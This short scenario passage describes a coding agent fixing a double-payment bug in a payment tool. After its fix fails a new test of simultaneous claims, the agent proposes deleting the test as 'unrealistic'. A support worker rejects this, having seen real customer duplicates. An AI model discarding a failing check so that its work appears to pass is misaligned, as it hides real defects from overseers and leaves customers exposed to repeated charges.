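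After the double payment is discovered, the support worker adds a test case in which two claims on one order arrive together. The coding agent tries a fix, which fails the new test, and then proposes deleting the test as "unrealistic". The agent doesn't have permission to delete it, so the proposal goes to the support worker. The support worker has just read messages from three customers whose phones sent the form twice, and keeps the test. The agent then has to fix the payment tool.
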